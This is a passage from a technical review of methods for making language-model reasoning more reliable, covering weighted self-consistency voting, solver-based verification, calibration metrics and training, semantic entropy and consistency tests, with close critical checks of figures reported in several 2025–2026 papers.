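| SVAMP, centroid | +0.90 | +1.30 | +1.20 | +1.34 | −0.20 | +0.91 |
| SVAMP, cosine | +0.40 | +1.70 | +0.50 | −0.33 | +2.58 | +0.97 |
| StrategyQA, centroid | +6.11 | −7.28 | −1.60 | 0.00 | −5.38 | −1.63 |
| StrategyQA, cosine | +13.53 | −2.63 | +7.89 | +8.15 | +0.50 | +5.49 |

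Centroid weighting did worse than the plain vote in 6 of the 15 cases, so it isn't a dependable improvement. Cosine weighting did worse in only 2, but some of its 13 gains are tiny. On AQuA-RAT, one question is worth 0.39 points, so Llama 2's gain there is about half a question. In three cases, the gain is smaller than the variation in accuracy that Knappe and colleagues list for the same model and dataset.

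The largest gains, on StrategyQA, are hard to reconcile with the formula. On a yes-or-no question, each similarity between a "yes" chain and a "no" chain adds equally to both totals, so only the similarities within each side affect the result. In a six-to-four vote, the similarities among the four minority chains sum to at most 16, if the chains are identical. Those among the six majority chains sum to 6, for each chain's similarity to itself, plus 30 times their average similarity to one another. The minority can therefore win only if that average is below one third, and chains that argue for the same answer should normally be much more alike than that.

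Cosine weighting should rarely change the result unless the vote is tied. With ten independent samples, the expected share of ties is at most 24.6%. If the plain vote breaks ties at random, it already gets half of them right, so even a perfect tie-breaker would add at most 12.3 points, less than the 13.5 points Llama 2 gained.

Unreadable answers may partly explain the gains from weighting. On StrategyQA, where random guessing would score about 50%, Llama 2's plain vote scored 48.9%. Knappe and colleagues also tried sorting the chains into two clusters and keeping the larger one, which scored 17.6% with Llama 3 and 22.0% with GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark. Scores this low suggest that many outputs contained no answer the software could read, or that something went wrong in the scoring. If so, weighting may have raised scores by favouring readable chains, which has little to do with better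 reasoning.

In the current version of the paper, Knappe and colleagues thank an outside reader, Yifeng He, for finding inconsistencies in the main results table and the section that discusses it. They say they have fixed these but don't list what changed. The corrected averages follow from the individual results.

A second table, on removing outliers, still has problems. Here the idea is to discard chains whose embeddings lie far from the rest and then take a plain vote. Knappe and colleagues tried three standard filters. These are the scores for two of the models, with the best settings for each filter:

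| Method | AQuA-RAT, Llama 3 8B | AQuA-RAT, GPT-4o mini | SVAMP, Llama 3 8B | SVAMP, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 45.28% | 83.07% | 73.33% | 89.80% |
| Isolation forest | 72.25% | 70.86% | 84.44% | 84.44% |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.10% | 71.65% | 82.57% | 82.57% |
| One-class SVM | 68.39% | 70.87% | 82.11% | 82.11% |

On SVAMP, Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini have identical scores under all three filters, and their scores averaged over all settings also match, apart from one difference of 0.01. Their plain-vote scores are 16 points apart, so the other scores would not match this closely by chance. Someone probably copied one model's column into the other's. The filters either helped Llama 3 by about 10 points or hurt GPT-4o mini by 5 to 8, depending on which column is right.

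The AQuA-RAT scores are just as strange. With filtering, GPT-4o mini's score appears to fall by about 12 points and Llama 3's to rise by 23 to 27. But a filter only removes chains, and the best nearest-neighbour setting had a threshold of 90%, which would discard about one chain in ten. Removing so few votes matters only when the count is very close, so it is hard to see how it could raise a model's score from 45% to 68%. All six filtered scores lie between 68% and 73%, although the two models' plain-vote scores were 38 points apart. A mix-up between the two models' outputs could produce this pattern, but so could other mistakes. The filter results for these two models shouldn't count as evidence for or against filtering.

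Even where the numbers are sound, the "best settings" were chosen by their scores on the test questions themselves, so those scores partly reflect luck. With GPT-3.5 on AQuA-RAT, the isolation forest scored 65.3% with its best settings and 63.7% on average over all settings, compared with 59.4% without any filter, so most of the gain remains after averaging. For Llama 2, the one-class SVM scored higher than the plain vote with its best settings (26.7% against 24.8%) but slightly lower on average (24.3%).

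Oh and Lee provide some outside evidence on whether ready-made embeddings can judge chains of reasoning. They replaced their trained tokens with SBERT, an off-the-shelf model for sentence embeddings, and kept the rest of their method. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 43.9%, while a plain vote scored 52.5%. Training SBERT to group chains by their final answer raised accuracy to 50.4%. This suggests that a general-purpose embedding captures what a chain is about better than whether its arithmetic is right. It doesn't replicate Knappe and colleagues' experiment, because Oh and Lee's method picks the most central chain instead of adding up weights for each answer. A right and a wrong chain can differ by a single subtraction, as in the egg problem, and Knappe and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings can miss small differences in reasoning.

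### Checking the steps

One way to catch a missing subtraction is to compare the chains step by step. Liu and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection*, call this structured self-consistency. They sample k solutions and score each statement s by the share of solutions that contain it:

SC(s) = (1/k) · (number of solutions containing s)

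The method scores each link between two statements in the same way. It then treats each solution as a graph, with statements as points and logical dependencies as arrows, and compares the graphs' overall shapes. It draws more samples when agreement is low and stops early when agreement is high.

Liu and Fang report that 79.1% of the resulting proofs were valid, compared with 62.4% for a single attempt, 67.8% for a vote over ten attempts and 74.9% for a baseline that used outside tools such as Wolfram Alpha. These would be large gains, but the paper doesn't support them well. It names four models but gives only one score per method, without saying which model produced it, and it doesn't name the test sets. The abstract reports an 8.3% improvement in valid proofs, while the results table implies 16.7 points over a single attempt. For algebra, the abstract reports 9.6% and the table implies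 15.5 points. Neither figure in the abstract matches the gap to any of the five baselines. The reported 56.3% saving in computation is close to the drop in samples, from 10 to 4.3 on average, but the paper's measure of computation fell by only 46%.

The supporting theory contains an error too. Liu and Fang derive a standard bound on the number of samples a vote needs,

k ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / (1 − 2τ)²

where τ is the model's error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong majority. For τ = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, they conclude that 12 samples are enough. The formula gives 58. It is a cautious bound, so fewer would do in practice, but an exact calculation shows that a majority of 11 independent samples would still be wrong 7.8% of the time. They also acknowledge that their method can miss consistent errors.

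### Checks from outside the model

Every method so far draws on the model's own samples, but a search engine or a logic program can add information that the samples lack. *SERC* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses web search to correct long answers. It splits a draft into individual facts, writes one search query per sentence, and labels each fact as supported, contradicted or not found. It then corrects the contradicted facts, deletes those not found, and rewrites the text.

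On biographies written by Llama-3-8B, the share of supported facts rose from 59.8% to 85.7%. When the model questioned its own draft without searching, the share fell to 55.5%, but with search results it rose to 72.7%, so much of the gain came from the search. Deletion also contributed, because the average biography shrank from 23.9 facts to 18.5. By these figures, supported facts per biography rose from roughly 14 to 16, and unsupported facts fell from about 10 to 3. A rival method that researches every claim separately left more of both, about 18 supported and 5 unsupported, so which method is better depends on whether the reader minds omissions or errors more.

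For logic puzzles, the outside check can be a solver, a program that works out mechanically what follows from a set of formal statements. The solver doesn't make reasoning errors, but the language model first has to translate the puzzle into formal statements, and can do so incorrectly. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, a 2025 conference paper by Raza and Milic-Frayling, presents a way to catch such mistakes called Semantic Self-Verification.

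One example comes from a law school admission test. Six technicians repair radios, televisions and VCRs, and Stacy doesn't repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model may wrongly translate this as "there is some type that Stacy and Yolanda don't both repair". To test the translation, the method has the model write one concrete case that the rule should allow, where Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions, and one that it should forbid, where both repair televisions. The solver then tests both cases against the formal rule. The faulty translation permits the forbidden case, so the check fails. If every rule in the puzzle passes, the method marks the answer as verified. Otherwise it can repair the translation or try again at a different temperature.

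With GPT-4, the method scored higher than every baseline on all five benchmarks. The largest gain was on the 230 law school questions:

| Method | Accuracy on the law school questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct answer | 33.3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 35.1% |
| Logic-LM, an earlier system with a solver | 43.0% |
| Semantic Self-Verification without repairs or extra temperatures | 55.7% |
| Semantic Self-Verification | 71.3% |

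The fourth row shows that 12.7 of the 28.3 points gained over Logic-LM came from better ways of writing the solver's code. The other 15.6 came from checking, repairing and retrying. Some of those 15.6 points may come from making more attempts, since the full method can generate translations at four temperatures. Raza and Milic-Frayling didn't compare it with a vote over equally many attempts. They also copied the baseline scores from a 2023 paper instead of running those methods again. On two of the other benchmarks, the gain over Logic-LM was only about 2 points.

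The "verified" mark may be more valuable than the gain in accuracy. On the law school questions, the method verified 21.7% of its answers, or about 50, and 94% of these matched the benchmark's answer key. Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the key was wrong on the other 6% and confirmed this against the original exam answers, which raises the accuracy of the verified answers to 100%. About 65% of the unverified answers were right. Across all five benchmarks, the method verified roughly 1,000 answers. About ten disagreed with the keys, and the researchers attributed all of these to errors in the keys. Verification is a much stronger sign that an answer is right than agreement among samples, though 50 answers without a mistake are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6% on questions that hard.

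Verification depends on a capable model. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the method verified none of the law school answers, and Logic-LM had higher overall accuracy on two of the five benchmarks. Five wrong answers also passed the check. In one, GPT-3.5 had translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formal rule and the test case, so the solver correctly found that the two agreed.

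## Experiments on calibration

Testing a model's confidence requires many answers and a measure of how well the confidence matches the results. Researchers mostly use three measures, which can rank the same two confidence scores differently.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and computes

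ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |acc_b − conf_b|

where n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b the share of those that are right, and conf_b their average confidence. Zero is the best possible value.

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p_i in each answer and the outcome c_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − c_i)²

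Lower is better here too.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions several times, and the software uses the share of samples that gave the most common answer as its confidence in that answer. On 60 questions, all samples agree, and 48 of those answers are right. On the other 40, 60% of the samples give the most common answer, and 24 of those answers are right.

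The first group has a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 80%, while the second has 60% for both. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. For the Brier score, the 12 fully confident errors add 1 each, the 24 right answers at 60% add 0.16 each, and the 16 wrong ones add 0.36 each. The total is 21.6, or 0.216 per question. For AUROC, the 72 right and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62.

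Now compare a program that ignores the question and always prints 72%, the model's overall accuracy:

| Confidence score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.12 | 0.216 | 0.62 |
| Always 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| Agreement, with 100% relabelled as 80% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |

The constant score beats agreement on two of the three measures, although it is useless for deciding which answers to trust, and recalibrating it would not change that. The last row shows that the agreement score was only miscalibrated. With an answer key, we can find that answers with full agreement are correct 80% of the time on questions like these and set their score to 80%. This corrects the calibration without changing the ranking.

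*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained several versions of a 30-billion-parameter model to state their confidence on maths problems. One version had an ECE of 0.023, the second best of the seven compared, but its AUROC was only 0.508, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It was right 82.8% of the time, and its Brier score of 0.143 was about what it would have got by stating 82.8% confidence in every answer (0.142).

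Readers can check a published ECE against the average confidence and overall accuracy. The ECE can never be smaller than the gap between the two, because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel out in an average but not in the ECE. Some published results fail this check. In the example, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 72%, so the ECE must be at least 0.12.

### Agreement among samples

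The vote count in self-consistency also provides a confidence score without extra computation. Wang and colleagues motivate the method by noting that people trust an answer more when different ways of thinking lead to it. Their comment on calibration concerns a different score, the probability that the model assigns to each chain of thought. These probabilities were nearly the same for all chains, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model "is not well calibrated" and can't distinguish well between right and wrong solutions. By the definitions above, they found poor discrimination, since a nearly constant score can still be perfectly calibrated, as the 72% example shows. Their finding is a reason to look for a better score than chain probability, but it doesn't establish that agreement is better.

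Agreement is also biased upwards when there are few samples. The winning answer is partly the one that happened to come up most often, so its share of the votes tends to exceed its true probability. If each sample on a yes-or-no question is right half of the time, so is the vote. With five samples, the winner has all five votes with probability 2/32, four with probability 10/32 and three with probability 20/32. Its average share is therefore 69%, which is 19 points higher than the vote's accuracy. The average share is 75% with three samples and still about 56% with 40.

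Drawing more samples removes this bias but not the bias from consistent errors, where all the samples agree on the same wrong answer no matter how many are drawn. In Bahuguna's tests, even the answers with the highest agreement were often wrong.

### Stated confidence

Verbalised confidence takes the least computation of the scores, since it needs only one answer and a request such as "how confident are you, from 0 to 1?" Its main weakness is that models write the same few high numbers nearly every time. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and they gave high confidence for most of their wrong answers too.

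Overconfidence is most damaging on questions the model can't answer. Before calibration training, Finlay and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model got 3.6% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.887, so it typically claimed around 90% confidence.

A model's token probabilities aren't always a better measure of its confidence than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared several confidence scores for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Stated confidence had an ECE between 0.149 and 0.360, compared with 0.684 to 0.750 for the probability of the answer's tokens.

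Miao and Ungar also tested SteerConf, a scaffold from 2025 that asks for confidence under several wordings, from very cautious to very confident, and combines the replies:

| Model | ECE, plain request → SteerConf | Squared error, plain request → SteerConf |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.463 | 0.084 → 0.406 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.243 | 0.159 → 0.201 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.195 | 0.167 → 0.259 |

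SteerConf reduced the ECE for two models but tripled it for the third, and the squared error rose for all three. Miao and Ungar tested it as a rival to their own method, so they had little reason to tune it. Still, these results suggest that rewording the request for confidence doesn't reliably improve calibration in a new model.

### Semantic entropy

Counting votes requires answers that match exactly. Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in a 2024 paper in *Nature* as a way to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, set out how it works. The software samples several answers to one question; the *Nature* paper used ten. A second model then judges which answers mean the same thing, which can take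 up to 45 comparisons for ten answers. Finally, the software counts the answers in each group and computes

SE = −Σ (c_j / N) · ln(c_j / N)

where N is the number of answers and c_j the number with meaning j.

Suppose a model is asked ten times where the Eiffel Tower is. If all ten answers mean Paris, the semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Paris and four mean Rome, it is 0.67. If six mean Paris and the other four name four different cities, it is 1.23, and if all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. Voting would give Paris 60% in both the second and third cases, whereas semantic entropy also depends on how the minority answers split. A second version of the formula replaces the counts with the model's probabilities for the sampled answers, added up within each group and rescaled to sum to one.

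Semantic entropy ranges from 0 to ln N for N sampled answers, so it isn't a probability. Computing an ECE for it requires first using an answer key to convert entropies into accuracies. Tests of semantic entropy normally report AUROC, which measures discrimination, not calibration. The method targets errors that vary from sample to sample. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0, as it is when the model consistently answers correctly.

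Ten samples and dozens of comparisons per question require a lot of computation. Ciosek and colleagues report that their own estimator reaches the same AUROC with 59% as many samples. It draws more samples for harder questions and makes better use of the model's probabilities. For example, if the model assigns probability 0.9 to the answer "Paris", all other meanings together can have at most 0.1, so even one sample limits how large the entropy can be, whereas the counting formula always gives 0 after one sample.

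Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use only one answer. Their score measures how uncertain the model was at each token, takes the average and the maximum over the answer, and compares both with values from answers known to be correct. The team, at JPMorganChase, tested the score with ten models on eight sets of questions and found it statistically indistinguishable from methods that need many samples. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the methods are equal, and the team was again testing its own method. Still, the result is a good reason to try a single-sample score before generating ten samples.

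### How the grading inflated detection scores

An AUROC depends on which answers the tester marks as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how much this can matter by re-evaluating semantic entropy and five other detectors. Many earlier studies had graded free-text answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the answer key. A common rule marks an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3.

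This rule penalises long answers. If the key is a single word and the answer has w words including that one, the score is 2 / (w + 1). "It's Paris" scores 0.67 and passes. "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores 0.2 and fails, though it is just as correct. With a one-word key, every answer of six or more words fails. A detector that only flags long answers will then appear to catch errors, because the grader has marked those answers wrong.

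For the re-evaluation, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (longer factual questions). They graded every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with a model judge, GPT-4o mini. To check the judge, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" grades, compared with 73.6% of the judge's. Both methods caught 95.7% of the real errors. The researchers had deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures overstate how often each is mistaken on ordinary answers.

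The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three question sets:

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L → judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 → 0.617 | 0.679 → 0.633 |
| Eigenscore (from internal values) | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
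| Effective rank (from internal values) | 0.765 → 0.638 | 0.765 → 0.611 |
| LogDet (from internal values) | 0.545 → 0.520 | 0.678 → 0.544 |

All six detectors scored lower on Mistral under the judge's better grading than under ROUGE-L, but three of them improved slightly or moderately on Llama. How much ROUGE-L inflated the scores therefore depended on the model as well as the detector. Semantic entropy held up best. It trailed Eigenscore for both models under ROUGE-L but ranked first for both under the judge.

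The largest single drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The abstract calls this a 45.9% fall, but that percentage is relative to the new score. Relative to the old score, the fall is 31.5%. Since a coin flip scores 0.5, the most informative comparison may be the lead over chance, which shrank from 0.352 to 0.084.

The researchers then tested answer length as a detector, with five worked examples in the prompt and the judge as grader. The average length of the ten samples had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy, which groups the ten answers by meaning, scored 0.773 and 0.732, only 0.05 and 0.02 higher. In the six combinations of model and question set, length tied with semantic entropy once and beat it once. The length of a single answer reached 0.671 and 0.693. Wrong answers were longer on average, so length gives some information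 on short factual questions, but it would probably be a poor guide where a correct answer has to be long.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Reasoning could improve calibration because a model that works through a problem may detect a mistake or a lack of progress. It could also make calibration worse. If a model adopts a wrong idea early, the rest of its reasoning may support that idea, and the finished chain may lead it to state too much confidence in its answer.

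Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue for the second effect. They wrote 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slides back 2 each night. (The answer is 8, since on the eighth day it reaches the top before it can slide.) Llama-3.1-8B answered each question under four prompts, which ranged from "answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work. The model then rated its confidence from 0 to 1. Average confidence in this table is the sum of their accuracy and overconfidence figures:

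| Reasoning requested | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 46.1% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 98.1% | 73.2% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 98.9% | 65.3% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 98.4% | 73.9% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The paper's central claim, that calibration is worst at light reasoning, depends on the ECE values in the last column. But those values are impossible if they describe the same answers as the rest of the table. With 49.3 points of overconfidence, the ECE must be at least 0.493, which is more than ten times the published figure. The published ECEs in the other three rows are also below their minimum possible values.

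The overconfidence figures show the opposite. Asking for heavy reasoning halved overconfidence. Accuracy rose by almost 28 points, but stated confidence rose by only 3 because it was already close to the maximum. Only the step from light to medium reasoning fits the paper's title, with accuracy falling by 7.9 points. Hiremath and Hiremath estimate they had 40 to 50 usable answers per prompt, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. They also had to discard 58% of all responses, mostly because these lacked a readable answer or confidence, and acknowledge that this may have removed the less confident ones.

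Their theoretical explanation has a similar problem. It assumes that the model's first idea determines whether the final answer is right. If that were so, longer reasoning could not raise accuracy, but here it did. They also propose, but haven't tested, a rule that stops the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds agreement among samples by 10 points. In their results, the model was most overconfident with no reasoning, so the rule could stop the reasoning when more of it would help. They add that the rule would miss consistent errors.

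*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, by Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), is broader, covering nine open models, six of them reasoning models, and 21,500 multiple-choice questions. After the model had reasoned, the researchers appended "So, the answer is" and used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. All nine models were overconfident even after reasoning, with an ECE between 0.121 and 0.415. The experiment can't show that reasoning causes the overconfidence, because the main comparison has no condition without reasoning. It also measured token probabilities, whereas Hiremath and Hiremath measured stated confidence, and the two can differ a lot within one model.

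Ozaki and colleagues then tried a simple prompt scaffold. They used regression to find words and phrases associated with high confidence, such as "looking" and "option", and told the model to avoid the top five. The ECE fell in seven of the nine models. It fell most, from 0.245 to 0.079, in a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. However, that model's accuracy also fell from 62.0% to 25.1%, about chance level, and its AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.528. Its ECE improved because its confidence happened to match its much lower accuracy. Accuracy also dropped in three other models, by 0.6 to 10 points, although the abstract describes the method as working without loss of performance.

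A control experiment casts more doubt on the explanation. The researchers told the models to use the supposedly overconfident phrases. If the explanation were right, this should have raised the ECE, but the ECE fell in five of the nine models. Any instruction about wording may disturb the reasoning enough to change the ECE.

Miao and Ungar describe a "reasoning contamination effect". In the model's internal values, they found one direction that separates high from low stated confidence and another that separates questions the model tends to get right from those it gets wrong. When they prompted the model for only a confidence rating, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they prompted it for a rating and a solution together, the directions were opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63. But the model had to give the rating before the solution,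 so it hadn't reasoned about the problem when it stated its confidence. The experiment shows an effect of combining two tasks in one prompt and is not evidence on whether a longer chain of reasoning helps.

A more direct test is to ask the same model for its confidence before and after it reasons. Finlay and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained to give both numbers. On three question sets outside its training subject, its confidence rose by 5.0 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. The reasoning therefore gave the model some usable information about whether its answer was right, though the changes were small, and a model without this training might not use it.

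Training a model to reason has produced less favourable results than giving it more room to reason. Developers often improve reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finlay and colleagues applied this to two models and rewarded only correct answers. The ECE rose in all eight combinations of model and question set, from 0.248 to 0.400 in one case, and the AUROC fell in seven. Wang, Luo and colleagues found a milder effect with Qwen3-8B. Its ECE improved from 0.344 to 0.315 on mathematics, the subject of the training, but worsened from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects.

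Most of the apparent conflict comes from different measurements. Longer reasoning can reduce overconfidence just by raising accuracy, because stated confidence is already near its maximum. Training for correct answers does not reward the model for stating low confidence, and outside the training subject, accuracy may not improve to offset this. The evidence on longer reasoning is thin, however, because the only experiment here that varied the length of reasoning without otherwise changing the model had 47 questions and faulty ECE figures.

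### Training for calibrated confidence

If rewarding correct answers alone encourages overconfidence, the obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence as well. This changes the model's weights, so it isn't a scaffold, but it gives an idea of what prompts and voting are competing with. A method from 2025 called RLCR uses the reward

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is 2cq − c². This is highest at c = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. At that point the expected reward equals q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

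*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward, written in a different form, on factual questions. Training reduced the model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and its Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant confidence of 35.8% would have had a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned more than its average accuracy. The share of its errors with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. One of the figures from before training looks doubtful. The paper lists an overconfidence gap of 0.523, but if the gap means average confidence minus accuracy, it cannot be larger than the ECE, which was 0.383.

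Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces, and these models almost never state a low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues set out to remove this limit. They show that training pushes a model towards or away from a confidence value in proportion to how often the model already uses it. A model that writes "95%" nearly every time therefore learns very slowly to write "30%" in the cases where that would earn a higher reward.

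The method, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers from the model for each training question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, its success rate is 40%, so the right answers get a target of 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Across all 50 answers, the targets average 40%, which matches the success rate. The training set has equal numbers of examples at each target value so that the model learns to use the whole confidence scale. The model learns confidence from all of the answers but reasoning only from the right ones.

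The researchers tested their method with Qwen3-8B on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight from other subjects, after training on mathematics only:

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other subjects | AUROC, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

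On other subjects, CalibSFT alone nearly halved the ECE but reduced the AUROC, so the model's confidence was lower but also less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The combination was best on all four measures. CalibSFT also improved the ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods, with reductions in ECE ranging from 0.014 to 0.306. Average accuracy rose by one to two points. An ECE of 0.182 on unfamiliar subjects is still large.

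CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues at Cohere, has the model state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how likely it is to solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with its success rate over many attempts. After answering, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and training compares this estimate with the actual result. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 maths problems and tested the second estimate.

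On another 1,000 maths problems, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best rival method, and the highest AUROC, at 0.806. For the larger model, the ECE was 0.022, effectively the same as the best rival's 0.023, but that rival gave nearly constant scores and had an AUROC of 0.508. Accuracy was one to two points lower than with training for correct answers alone. The team built simplified versions of several rival methods itself, and used scores on these same 1,000 problems to choose which checkpoint from each training run to report.

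The results on other subjects are more informative, because the team made no choices based on them. On GPQA Diamond, CALIBER's ECE with the larger model was 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best rival. On TriviaQA the two were close, at 0.111 and 0.119. On SimpleQA, where the models were right only about 5% of the time, CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 with the smaller model and 0.399 with the larger one, so both remained badly overconfident.

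The team also swapped the two training targets to test whether matching each number to its own target matters. On the original maths problems, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped (ECE 0.024). In all six tests on other subjects, the matched version had the lower ECE, often by more than 0.1. This supports matching the targets for unfamiliar questions, where it is most useful.

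Miao and Ungar change the model's internal values while it runs, without changing its weights. They first fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts from these values how often the model will solve a problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the model's success rate over 50 attempts, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. They then computed the average difference between the internal values that go with high and low stated confidence. Adding a multiple of this difference raises the confidence the model writes, and subtracting it lowers it. For each question, the software picks the multiple that should make the stated confidence match the probe's prediction.

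On competition mathematics, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar scored confidence against the success rate over 50 attempts rather than the correctness of a single answer, as is standard, so their squared errors aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores. The final confidence is also an average over 50 steered replies. They didn't compare the method with the simplest alternative, showing the user the probe's prediction directly. Since the steering aims to reproduce that number, it is unclear what the model's own statement adds. Both approaches need access to the model's internal values, as latent self-consistency does.

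## Tests of whether a model agrees with itself

Consistency tests compare a model's answers with one another. Unlike calibration tests, which compare a model's confidence with an answer key, many of them also work on questions that nobody can answer yet. They all check what Pres and colleagues call self-consistency, which means that a model's answers to related questions relate to each other as the questions do.

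### How the tests work

Most of the common tests need only a small change to a question. This table uses the problem of Janet's ducks:

| Test | Change | Consistent result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | None | The same answer every time |
| Rewording | "What is Janet's daily income from eggs?" | The same answer |
| Changed name | Janet becomes Maria | The same answer |
| Changed number | 16 eggs become 20 | An answer $8 higher |
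| Reordered options | The option "$18" moves from (a) to (c) | The same option under its new letter |
| Negation | "Is it true that she makes $18?" becomes "Is it false?" | The opposite reply |
| Self-check | The tester shows the model its own answer and asks if it is right | "Yes" |

Changing a number can expose faulty reasoning that the other tests miss. The wrong chain from the egg problem multiplied the price by the 7 eggs Janet used, so it gives $14 whether there are 16 eggs or 20. A model that always reasoned this way would pass the tests for repetition, rewording and names. Testers usually work out the right answer to each variant and compare the model's accuracy on the variants and the original. Lower accuracy on the variants suggests that the model memorised the original question, though new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

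The simplest score for repeated runs is the share of answer pairs that match. The five sampled chains for the egg problem ended in $26, $18, $14, $18 and $18. Only three of the ten possible pairs match, so the score is 30%, although 60% of the chains gave the most common answer. A stricter score, usually written pass^k, counts a question only if all k attempts are right. If the attempts are independent and each is right with probability p, the question counts with probability p^k, which falls as k grows. Published consistency figures are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same score and number of runs.

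Rewording tests also need repeated runs of the same wording as a control, because a model's answers can differ by chance. If its answers match in 90% of repeated runs and 88% of rewordings, the wording has had little effect.

A model can pass a self-check by approving every answer. Testers can guard against this by mixing in wrong answers that the model should reject.

### Survey answers

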